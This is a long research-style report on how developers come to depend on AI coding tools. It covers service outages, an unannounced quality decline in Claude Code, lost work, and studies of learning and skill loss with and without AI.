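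Developers can sometimes switch to another model from the same provider. By 15:25 UTC on 3 September, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), so a Claude Code user could have moved to Fable 5.1 without changing tools. Employers may also restrict which tools developers can switch to. Orosz reports that Amazon barred its engineers from Claude Code and Codex until the spring of 2026 because it wanted them to improve its own agent, Kiro. Tauschek, who advises companies on technology, recommends keeping a backup account active and testing it on real tasks in advance, because prompts and tools that work with one model may not work with another.

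A second provider helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. According to the status pages, Claude Code was down for 0.56% of the 90 days and ChatGPT for 0.36%. If their faults were unrelated, both would have been down at once for less than three minutes. On 3 September, both had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. One morning's overlap could be a coincidence, and faults overlap more often when they cluster in working hours. There are also good reasons to expect providers to fail together.

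AI providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and many other products, and recovery took more than 14 hours. Customers usually can't tell which services share suppliers, so they may subscribe to two that could fail together.

When one provider goes down, its customers switch to others and can overload them, and programs that automatically retry failed requests add to the load. Tauschek suggests that this may have contributed to ChatGPT's problems on 3 September. The timing fits, since they began more than an hour after Claude's, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra traffic.

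A model that runs on the developer's own computer avoids these problems. Notebookcheck mentions Meta's free Muse Glimmer, which needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. It is weaker than the large cloud models, so it suits small changes better than the long tasks developers now give to agents.

### Seven weeks of worse answers

Between early March and late April 2026, Claude Code kept running but did worse work. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Anthropic's explanation comes down to three changes to the product around the model:

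- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to get faster answers. It later called this a mistake.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session. The tool seemed forgetful, and it used up customers' allowances faster.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. This measurably reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic reversed it four days later.

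Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April and then published its explanation, about seven weeks after the first change. Until then, users had to work out for themselves what was wrong. An agent can answer similar requests well one day and poorly the next, so a bad result might mean a harder task, a badly worded request or a messy project. Kris Kang, a product head at the software company JetBrains, told LeadDev that developers were left guessing whether the problem was their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it.

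Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and others studied the problem. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She concluded that the agent had stopped reading enough of a project before editing it, and that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

An unannounced decline can cause developers to lose more work than an outage, because it lasts longer and gives them no clear reason to switch. The period from 4 March to 20 April contained 33 full working days. If the decline had reduced a full-time user's output by just 5%, they would have lost about 13 hours of work, more than Claude Code's official downtime over a whole quarter, including nights and weekends. The 5% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure. Developers' complaints aren't a reliable way to estimate it, because developers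 in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up.

Suspicion about the cause also spread. In May, Orosz asked whether Anthropic had been hiding a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models, as it had after an earlier episode. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's statement that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse at times in August and early September 2025. A firm can partly protect itself by running its agent on the same test tasks every day, so that a drop in the score suggests a problem with the tool.

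### Work postponed and work lost

Suppose a developer with a coding agent finishes one task an hour, and the agent is down from 14:00 to 16:00. The developer stops working during the outage, then finishes the two missed tasks that evening. Output falls by 100% during those two hours, but the employer still gets a full day's output because the developer gave up two hours of free time.

| What the developer does | Tasks behind at 16:00 | Tasks behind the next morning |
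|---|---|---|
| Waits, then works two extra hours | 2 | 0 |
| Reviews colleagues' code, planned for 16:00 to 18:00, and does the tasks then | 2 | 0 |
| Codes by hand at 40% of the usual speed and stops at the usual time | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Waits and stops at the usual time | 2 | 2 |

A developer who does other useful work during an outage and returns to the AI-dependent work later that afternoon loses no time and doesn't have to catch up in the evening. This is possible only if the other work doesn't need AI, and developers have less of that kind of work the more they use agents. Code review that relies on an AI reviewer doesn't count, because the reviewer may be down too.

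Tasks left unfinished overnight delay everything after them. When a team has a long list of tasks, the ones it never gets to are usually the least important, so two missed tasks may be worth much less than two average ones. Delays matter more when there is a deadline, because a fix finished in the evening may be too late for that day's release.

Outages can also destroy work. Tauschek notes that when a request to a long-running agent fails, several minutes of work may be lost and changes may be left half made. On 29 September Anthropic warned that some messages sent during the first hour might not have been saved. Suppose the developer's agent had been working for 90 minutes when the service failed. If it had saved its progress in commits, it could continue from the last one. If not, it has to start again, after the developer finds out which files it had already changed. The agent's lost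 time may matter little if the developer can do something else meanwhile, but checking the files takes the developer's own time.

### How to measure what an outage costs

No published study appears to have measured developers' output during the 2026 outages. *AI and jobs*, the 2025 review of research on AI and productivity, cites the Italian ban as its example of a sudden loss of access. Researchers could study outages with the same time-stamped GitHub records that Kreitmeir and Raschky used. Because outages are frequent, they could combine dozens of them instead of relying on a single event like the Italian ban.

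The main comparison would be between heavy and light users of the tool that failed. Researchers would sort developers by how much they used it in the month before the outage, so that the outage couldn't affect the sorting. Public records are a poor measure of usage because most code written with Claude Code doesn't name the model. A firm's own usage logs would be much better.

Suppose 100 heavy users of Claude Code together close 60 issues on a normal weekday afternoon and 24 during an outage, while the total for 100 light users falls from 60 to 57. The heavy users' total drops by 36 and the light users' by 3, and the difference of 33 is 55% of the usual 60. This probably underestimates what heavy users lose, because the outage may also cause some of the light users' drop. Issues or merged pull requests are better measures than commits here, because agents inflate the number of commits.

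Researchers would then keep counting closed issues for at least a few days, because some people will catch up at the weekend. If heavy users close 25 more issues than usual over the next two days, and light users close as many as usual, then 25 of the 33 missing issues were only postponed and 8 were lost, or 13% of a normal afternoon's output. To learn whether people caught up by working longer hours, the researchers would also need to record working times or ask.

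The choice of outages also matters. Outages caused by too many users happen when developers are busiest, and heavy users may be busier than light users at those times. Outages with an outside cause avoid this problem. OpenAI traced the 23 July outage to a network maintenance failure at a supplier. It lasted from 7:44 to 14:26 California time, with a partial recovery in between, which was long enough to affect most of a working day.

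The outage's start time should come from failed requests, because companies post their notices late. Developers in time zones where it was night provide a check. At 14:00 UTC on 29 September it was 23:00 in Japan and few people there were at work, so a large gap between heavy and light users in Japan would suggest that something other than the outage caused it.

The same data could show how much switching tools helps during an outage. When only Claude fails, its heavy users can switch to Codex, but on 3 September many of them couldn't. If their output fell much further that day than in other Claude outages of similar length, the difference would be a very rough measure of how much a working backup helps, because 3 September was only one day.

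## How does dependence on AI coding tools develop?

The amount of work developers lose during an outage doesn't show whether they are dependent in the strict sense. Dependent developers may have dropped the habits they need to work without the tools, or be responsible for code they barely know. They may have made commitments they can't meet without the tools, or have too few colleagues left to share the work. They may also have lost skill, a possibility researchers have tested directly.

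### Habits

Before 2022, programmers who got stuck searched the web, read the documentation or asked a colleague. Programmers with an AI assistant can ask it first, and they gradually stop using the other methods. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of developers at companies, 42 of 57 respondents said assistants had transformed their development process. Many had stopped relying on Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

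Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, looked for changes in developers' habits using code editor logs from 800 computers, covering October 2022 to October 2024. The logs came from JetBrains, which makes the editors and their built-in AI assistant. Half the computers belonged to people who had used the assistant every month from April 2024, and half to people who had never used it. The table gives the average month-to-month change.

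| Action | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +8 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | -7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear change | -0.5 |

AI users typed more and more by hand during this period of autocomplete and chat, so they had not given up writing code. They also discarded more code and switched windows more often, perhaps to consult a chatbot outside the editor. In a separate survey of 62 professionals who used AI, only 26% had noticed more switching between tasks. In the same survey, 61% said their reliance on AI had grown since they started, and 15% that it had shrunk.

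The selection criteria probably exaggerate the contrast between the two groups. AI users had to be active in every month from April 2024, while non-users had to be active only in October 2022 and October 2024. A non-user who didn't use the editor for half a year counts as zero for those months, which pulls the non-users' trend down. The researchers also fitted one straight line to each group over the whole period, so the figures can't show whether behaviour changed when people adopted AI. They treat the differences as associations, since keen programmers may have adopted the assistant sooner.

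Other people's expectations can reinforce the habit of using AI tools. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models, quotes a participant whose professor had told them to use one to get paperwork over with. Another participant would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due, much like the METR participants who withheld tasks. This participant had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted they could.

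Most developers can return to their old habits, so a change in habits alone should only briefly leave them doing worse than if they had never adopted AI. In Italy, the loss had nearly vanished by the third week without ChatGPT, although it grew again in the fourth. The participant who had never coded without ChatGPT has no old habits to return to. Someone who started from the same point without AI would have had to learn to code unaided, so the gap between the two could be large and slow to close.

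### Work that only AI makes worth doing

AI also changes which jobs developers accept. Suppose a client offers $2,000 for a small phone app that must be written in the programming language Swift, and the developer knows only Python. Learning enough Swift to write the app by hand would take $3,000 worth of the developer's time, so without AI the developer declines. Directing an AI agent and checking its work takes $800 worth of time, so a developer who has an agent accepts the job and gains $1,200.

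In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Alexander Quispe and Kevin Xu built a model around jobs that aren't worth doing by hand but are worth doing with an agent. They then looked for such jobs in the public GitHub work of 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that named Claude as a co-author, and compared early adopters with developers who hadn't yet adopted it.

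In the month they adopted an AI coding tool, developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages than they otherwise would have, from a base of 0.9. The increase fell to 1.2 a month later and 0.7 after two months, then faded towards zero in the second half of the first year. Developers also started using about 1.2 more languages that were new to them in the adoption month, compared with a usual rate of 0.3 a month.

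The base of 0.9 languages makes the jump look larger than it is, because it includes months in which developers did no public work. In months when they used any programming language, they averaged 2.9. The adoption month always contains at least one public commit, so it is fairer to compare that month's roughly 3.4 languages with 2.9. When Quispe and Xu kept only developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months, the increase was still 2.1, but their base also included idle months.

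It is also uncertain whether Claude Code caused the increase. A developer may install it because they have just decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu call their results associations. When they left out every commit that named Claude, about two-thirds of the increase remained. Developers may have been editing the unfamiliar code themselves, or some of the remaining commits may contain unlabeled AI work. Quispe and Xu describe a wider range of work that developers can deliver with an agent, but don't claim that the developers could write those languages alone.

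Epoch AI found a similar increase in the amount of work. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each merged pull request from the 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. By these estimates, the share of working days with more than 24 hours of such work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

| Quarter | Working days recorded | Share holding 24 hours or more of manual work |
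|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| Third, 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| First, 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| Second, 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

The starting figure is two days out of 101, so the real rise began in 2026. The AI judges' estimates also varied, with the highest for a typical pull request 2.5 times the lowest. Even exact estimates would be only an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers wouldn't have done all of this work by hand.

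For the same reason, a developer who loses the agent can give up new work of this kind and be no worse off than if they had never used AI. The Python developer declines the next Swift app and loses the $1,200. But if they have promised a year of repairs on an app they already delivered, a fault that an agent could fix in half an hour may take them two days by hand, in a language they can't write. A developer who had never adopted AI would not have made that promise. The developer could pay someone who knows Swift or end support for the app, and the cost depends on the contract. Because Quispe and Xu counted only active languages, their data can't show whether developers later abandoned these projects or still had to maintain them.

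### The code that AI leaves behind

A team could also become dependent on AI if only AI can work with the code AI has written. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, a two-stage experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second, a randomized trial, 75 new participants were each given one of these solutions to extend without AI.

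People who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received code written by hand took 173. The margin of error on this difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so it isn't statistically significant. Code quality scores didn't differ significantly either. This evidence suggests that a team that lost AI could work on its AI-assisted code about as fast as on any other code.

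The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second stage to detect a medium-sized one. They assigned the work to 225, but only a third submitted a valid solution. The comparison therefore leaves out anyone who gave up because the code was confusing. About half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers had to rely on many of those people's own estimates of their time. The tools date from late 2024. Most participants in the AI group used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent.

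Everyone in the second stage was new to the code they received. On a real team, the person who repairs a program is often its author, and an author who typed every line knows things about it that one who approved an agent's changes does not. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) measured that difference by having 54 computer science students build a browser game resembling tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features to it, with only the chatbot available to both groups while they added the features.

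The students with the agent finished the first version faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on the questions. Their lead nearly disappeared when they had to extend the code, even though they started from a more complete program. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension. That comparison is weaker evidence because using the agent had affected how good the first versions were.

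These students fell back to about the level of the chatbot group, not clearly below it, but they had built only one small game in under an hour. A developer who has approved an agent's changes for a year has far more unread code to learn, which someone who wrote the same system by hand would already know. This gap should shrink as the developer reads the code, which takes days for one component and possibly months for a large product.

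Agents also have trouble with code written by agents. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that four leading agents completed fewer tasks, by up to 13.1%, when they had to build on an agent's code instead of a person's. If agents' code is harder for everyone to change, a team that stops using AI has a worse starting point than if its code had been handwritten. Still, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 1,000 files in 100 popular projects, reports that people made most of the later changes to AI-generated files, though some of them may have used AI without recording it. The AI-generated files also changed less often than handwritten ones, which could mean that they worked well or that few people needed them.

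Even if AI-written code is as easy to change as any other, teams that use agents tend to have more code to maintain. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week and without AI would spend 30 on upkeep and 70 on new features. With agents, it has built twice as much software, which would take 60 hours a week to maintain by hand. If it loses the agents, it has only 40 hours left for new features, 43% fewer than if it had never adopted AI. The team can undo this by retiring half of its software, which is easy if hardly anyone uses that half but expensive if customers have paid for it.

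### Targets, reviewers and headcount

Companies make plans that rely on developers using AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools and reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

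The announcement barely changed output, which rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use. AI is estimated to have multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09, a range that reflects uncertainty about how much of a company-wide rise in early 2026 came from AI. By a simple conversion, losing AI would cut current pull requests by 33% to 52%. Developers would return to roughly their old pace, but a manager who had promised customers features at the new pace would miss the deadlines.

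The company also came to rely on AI to review code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. But the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people were still reviewing about 2.4 times as many as before, though they approved more of them without comment. If developers went back to writing fewer changes, the reviewers could probably keep up without AI.

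Changes merged without human review are harder to make up for. By the end of the study, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, so at most the author knew that code, and agents had written much of it. The company reversed changes at a steady rate, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But the company kept the tools throughout, so the study can't show how it would manage without them.

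Some employers go beyond setting targets and require AI use. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Such dismissals remove the engineers whom an outage of the tools would affect least.

Cutting staff is the surest way for a firm to end up producing less without AI than it did before adopting it. In September 2026, Orosz relayed a Reuters report that Meta's leadership had decided to shrink teams by 60% because of AI, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his mind. If a company cut a team from ten engineers to four, each would have to produce 2.5 times as much to keep the team's output the same. Without AI, the four would produce 40% of the old output, even if they coded by hand as well as ever. Practice would not close that gap, and hiring six engineers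 takes months. Few firms seem to have made such cuts so far, since Chen and Stratton found no measurable fall in employment.

### Is it any different from relying on a compiler?

A compiler translates code into the instructions a processor runs, and few programmers could now write those instructions by hand. Most programmers depend on compilers in the strict sense that, if compilers vanished, they would do far worse than someone who had practised without them all along. Few people think relying on compilers was a mistake. On this view, dependence is ordinary specialization, in which people stop practising what a tool does well and spend the time on something more valuable.

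A simple calculation supports much of this. Take the never-adopted output as 1. An adopter produces U with AI and 1 − D without it, where D is the dependence shortfall. On average the adopter still comes out ahead as long as the share of time without AI is below

(U − 1)/(U − 1 + D)

| Uplift | Break-even time without AI, 15% dependence | Break-even time without AI, 60% dependence |
|---|---|---|
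| 1.1x | 40% | 14% |
| 1.4x | 73% | 40% |
| 2x | 87% | 63% |

Claude Code's official downtime is well under 1%, and outages on that scale come nowhere near cancelling the gain, even for a badly dependent developer. But the formula treats every unit of output as equally valuable, so it understates the damage if the AI tool fails just as the firm's own product breaks. A company that has used AI to cut staff while keeping output the same has a U of 1, so the formula gives it no margin. Its only gain is the wages it saves, which have to cover the output it loses whenever AI is unavailable.

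The comparison with compilers is weaker when it comes to continued access. A compiler usually runs on the developer's own computer, where an old version keeps working whatever happens to its maker. Only AI models that run locally can be kept in the same way, and they are weaker than hosted ones.

Compilers are also reliable enough that programmers rarely inspect their output and instead work from the source code. When an agent writes the source code, people have to check and maintain it. In Quispe and Xu's model, work delegated to an agent has no value if the developer can't specify and check it. A programmer who has forgotten how to write processor instructions can still use a compiler well, but one who no longer understands code gets less out of an agent.

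A search engine is a closer match for an AI assistant, since it also runs on someone else's servers and can return wrong answers. But search engines led programmers to pages that other people had written, and those pages were still there if one search engine failed. AI assistants give people less reason to write such pages. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite research showing that new posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 a month within six months of ChatGPT's release. A developer who loses AI and goes back to searching will therefore find fewer recent answers. This isn't dependence in the strict sense, because developers who never adopted AI will also find fewer.

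## Do developers lose skills when they rely on AI?

AI coding tools can affect developers' skills in three ways. Developers may never learn something because the tool did the part they would have learned from. They may lose a skill they already have because they stop practising it. They may also gain new skills, such as describing a task precisely or spotting mistakes in an agent's code. Researchers have run randomized trials on learning, but have hardly tested whether programmers' existing skills fade. Most of the evidence on new skills comes from surveys.

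### Learning a library with and without AI

Programmers often have to learn an unfamiliar library, or package of ready-made code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run for Anthropic, of 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library that helps a program do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records while handling missing ones. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

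The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the average AI user scored at about the 25th percentile of the other group. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the true time saving was probably somewhat larger.

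The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so experienced developers who use AI to learn something new may also learn less.

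Both groups took the quiz without AI, but only one had worked with it beforehand. Detecting dependence in the strict sense requires this kind of comparison. However, the comparison covers only one new skill and doesn't measure output.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
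|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

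The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. This suggests that developers can use AI and still learn. But the participants chose their own approach, so stronger or more curious programmers may have asked more about concepts and would have scored well anyway. Each row has two to seven people, so one unusual participant could shift its average a good deal.

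Shen and Tamkin found that people told to work as fast as possible learned less about one library, Trio, when they had an AI assistant. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, noted that people were treating their paper as proof that AI makes them "slower and dumber", which is a broader claim than the study supports. Nobody tested the participants again later, and the AI group might have caught up after a month of using Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, because developers using agents spend less time working out what to ask, but they didn't test this.

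*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who didn't, and includes a second test after a delay. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on a set of coding tasks in 16 minutes, while the other group scored 69% in 24 minutes. But the group without ChatGPT did better on a quiz about the material, both immediately afterwards and later. Right after the session, 24% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall a single line of the code, and later 41% couldn't. In the other group, one student couldn't on each occasion. Remembering lines of code is a poor measure of programming skill, though, since professionals look up exact wording all the time.

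### Exams that bar AI

People who study programming for weeks in a course do about as well in an exam without AI whether or not they used it while learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 participants, mostly school and university students. When the exam barred AI, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had learned without it, with a margin of error from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. When the exam allowed AI, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher.

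Shen and Tamkin found a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations, well outside that margin. Students in a course can make up for a lazy practice session before the exam, and their teachers may limit how they use the tool. Six of the ten studies also didn't assign students randomly, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Teenagers who practise with an unrestricted AI assistant can end up worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with a chat interface similar to ChatGPT, a second with an AI tutor that had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with ordinary materials such as textbooks. The students then sat an exam without AI.

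Students who had used the ordinary chat interface got 48% higher grades in practice and 17% lower grades in the exam than students without AI. The hint-giving tutor also raised practice grades, and it largely removed the harm to exam grades. According to PsyPost, most students with the ordinary interface asked it for the answer, and the answer it gave was right only 51% of the time, so some students were copying mistakes. A 2026 model would make far fewer errors in school mathematics, but students who copied its answers would still miss the practice. The tutor used both hints and teachers' input, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

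People learning to code are in a similar position to those students. Employed developers have other reasons to understand their work, since they may have to fix it, but deadlines encourage them to ask AI for the answer.

AI can also affect performance within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved a series of fraction problems, and those who had an AI assistant lost it without warning for the last three. In the more careful of the two fraction experiments, which first tested everyone's ability, people who had had AI solved 71% of those three problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Among the AI users, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the three problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. As in the Trio trial, people chose how to use the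 assistant.

People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so the difference between the groups probably has other causes. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers. Some of the AI group may also have been less willing to try, because they skipped 10% of the final problems compared with 7% for the others, though a difference that small could be chance. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right. The result is better evidence about the first hour of an AI outage than about lasting skill. A developer who has spent the morning approving an agent's changes may start slowly by hand even if they can code as well as ever.

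### Do existing skills fade?

No one appears to have published a study that tested experienced developers working without AI before and after a long period of relying on it. METR's trials did not include an earlier test of the same people. Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies that cover skill loss among experienced developers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews experiments in several fields and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

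The closest long-term evidence on programmers comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference of about 6% of the average gain.

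The slowdown in learning is small, and AI may not have caused it. Checking a program carefully before submitting it produces the same pattern, and the shift towards this pattern didn't clearly coincide with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. Yao found no significant slowdown among competitors who had qualified for elite contests that bar AI. Within this group, those who had started in the AI era and then moved further towards the pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds select people who use AI alongside their own practice rather than instead of it.

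The nearest evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics for a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, explains that they compared procedures from the three months before the clinics introduced AI with procedures from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

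The study has no group of doctors who never got AI, so the fall could have other causes, such as a different mix of patients or the season. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive in procedures without AI because they were getting used to having it in others.

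A Norwegian trial supports that interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

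The percentages are the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients.

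The Norwegian trial is a weak test of heavy reliance. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may have paid it little attention. The less experienced ones were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some did few procedures in the last phase. The trial is also only loosely comparable to programming, because a doctor with AI still carries out the whole examination, while a developer with an agent may write no code for months. A developer's skills could therefore fade more.

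Some people also learn from AI. In a call-centre study cited by Yao, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Yao also cites a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Senior developers might likewise learn from a good agent, while juniors might benefit or suffer depending on how they use it.

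### What developers say about their own skills

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about losing skills, or about missing what they used to learn along the way. Engineers who track down a difficult bug by hand learn how the system works by reading documentation and code, including parts that turn out not to matter to the bug. They miss this when an agent goes straight to the fault. One respondent said they used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI, and so lacked the expertise.

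Others weren't worried. One said their engineering skills were definitely wasting away but "could come back if they ever needed to". Another had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and a third felt that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. One senior engineer was confident because they had learned to program by hand, but said they would worry more if they were starting out.

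Malouf (2026), an engineer, describes the worry about losing skills in an essay in *Stack Underflow*, asking, "how can I manage what I'm forgetting how to do myself?"

Developers may underestimate what they have lost because they rarely test their skills while the tools work, and they can't notice losing a skill they never had. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 warning by Joyner and colleagues, based on research on aviation automation, that AI assistants may weaken people's skills without their noticing. METR's first trial showed that developers can misjudge even whether they are working faster.

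But developers may also overestimate the loss. Someone who has to look up basic syntax after a year with agents may feel that they have forgotten how to program, then recover in a few days. They may confuse losing a skill with missing work they enjoyed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, those with at least five years' experience rated software development lower with AI than without it on 22 of 26 items. Less experienced programmers gave similar ratings overall to work with and without AI, and rated finding and fixing bugs higher with it. Shen and Tamkin measured the largest gap in learning on debugging.

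Anthropic's respondents weren't anonymous and worked for the company that makes the tool, so they may have overstated its benefits. People with strong feelings about it may also have been more likely to respond. Developers can sometimes tell that they are learning less. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group reported learning less than the other group and also scored lower on the quiz. Balepur and colleagues' students said they understood their code less well when an agent had written it, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. However, participants in both studies were judging the previous hour, and it is much harder to judge how one's skills have changed over two years.

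### Directing and checking AI

Developers who write less code spend more time telling AI what to do and checking the result. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) call this supervisory engineering work. It includes directing, evaluating and correcting AI, so it covers shaping the work before and while AI does it as well as reviewing finished code. They surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times.

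Anthropic's engineers described learning what to hand over to AI, starting with simple questions and gradually moving to harder tasks, especially ones whose results they could check quickly. The company's records show a similar change over the six months to August 2025. Claude Code went from taking about 10 actions in a row without human input to about 21, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Better models could explain all of this, so the figures don't show that people had become better at directing them.

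These new skills partly rest on the old ones. One security engineer at Anthropic recognised that a solution from Claude was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone less experienced might have missed. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew little web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, as long as they had the agent. But they understood their code less well, which an employer who saw only the finished work couldn't have known.

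Some skills used to supervise AI, such as writing clear specifications and reviewing code, would still be useful without it because developers also need them when working with colleagues, but knowing which requests a particular model handles badly would not. Developers took up new languages with ChatGPT in Italy, and later with Claude Code, but this doesn't show what they could write unaided. Kevin Crowston, who studies how AI affects developers' learning, told Scientific American that people who perform well with AI in this way are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

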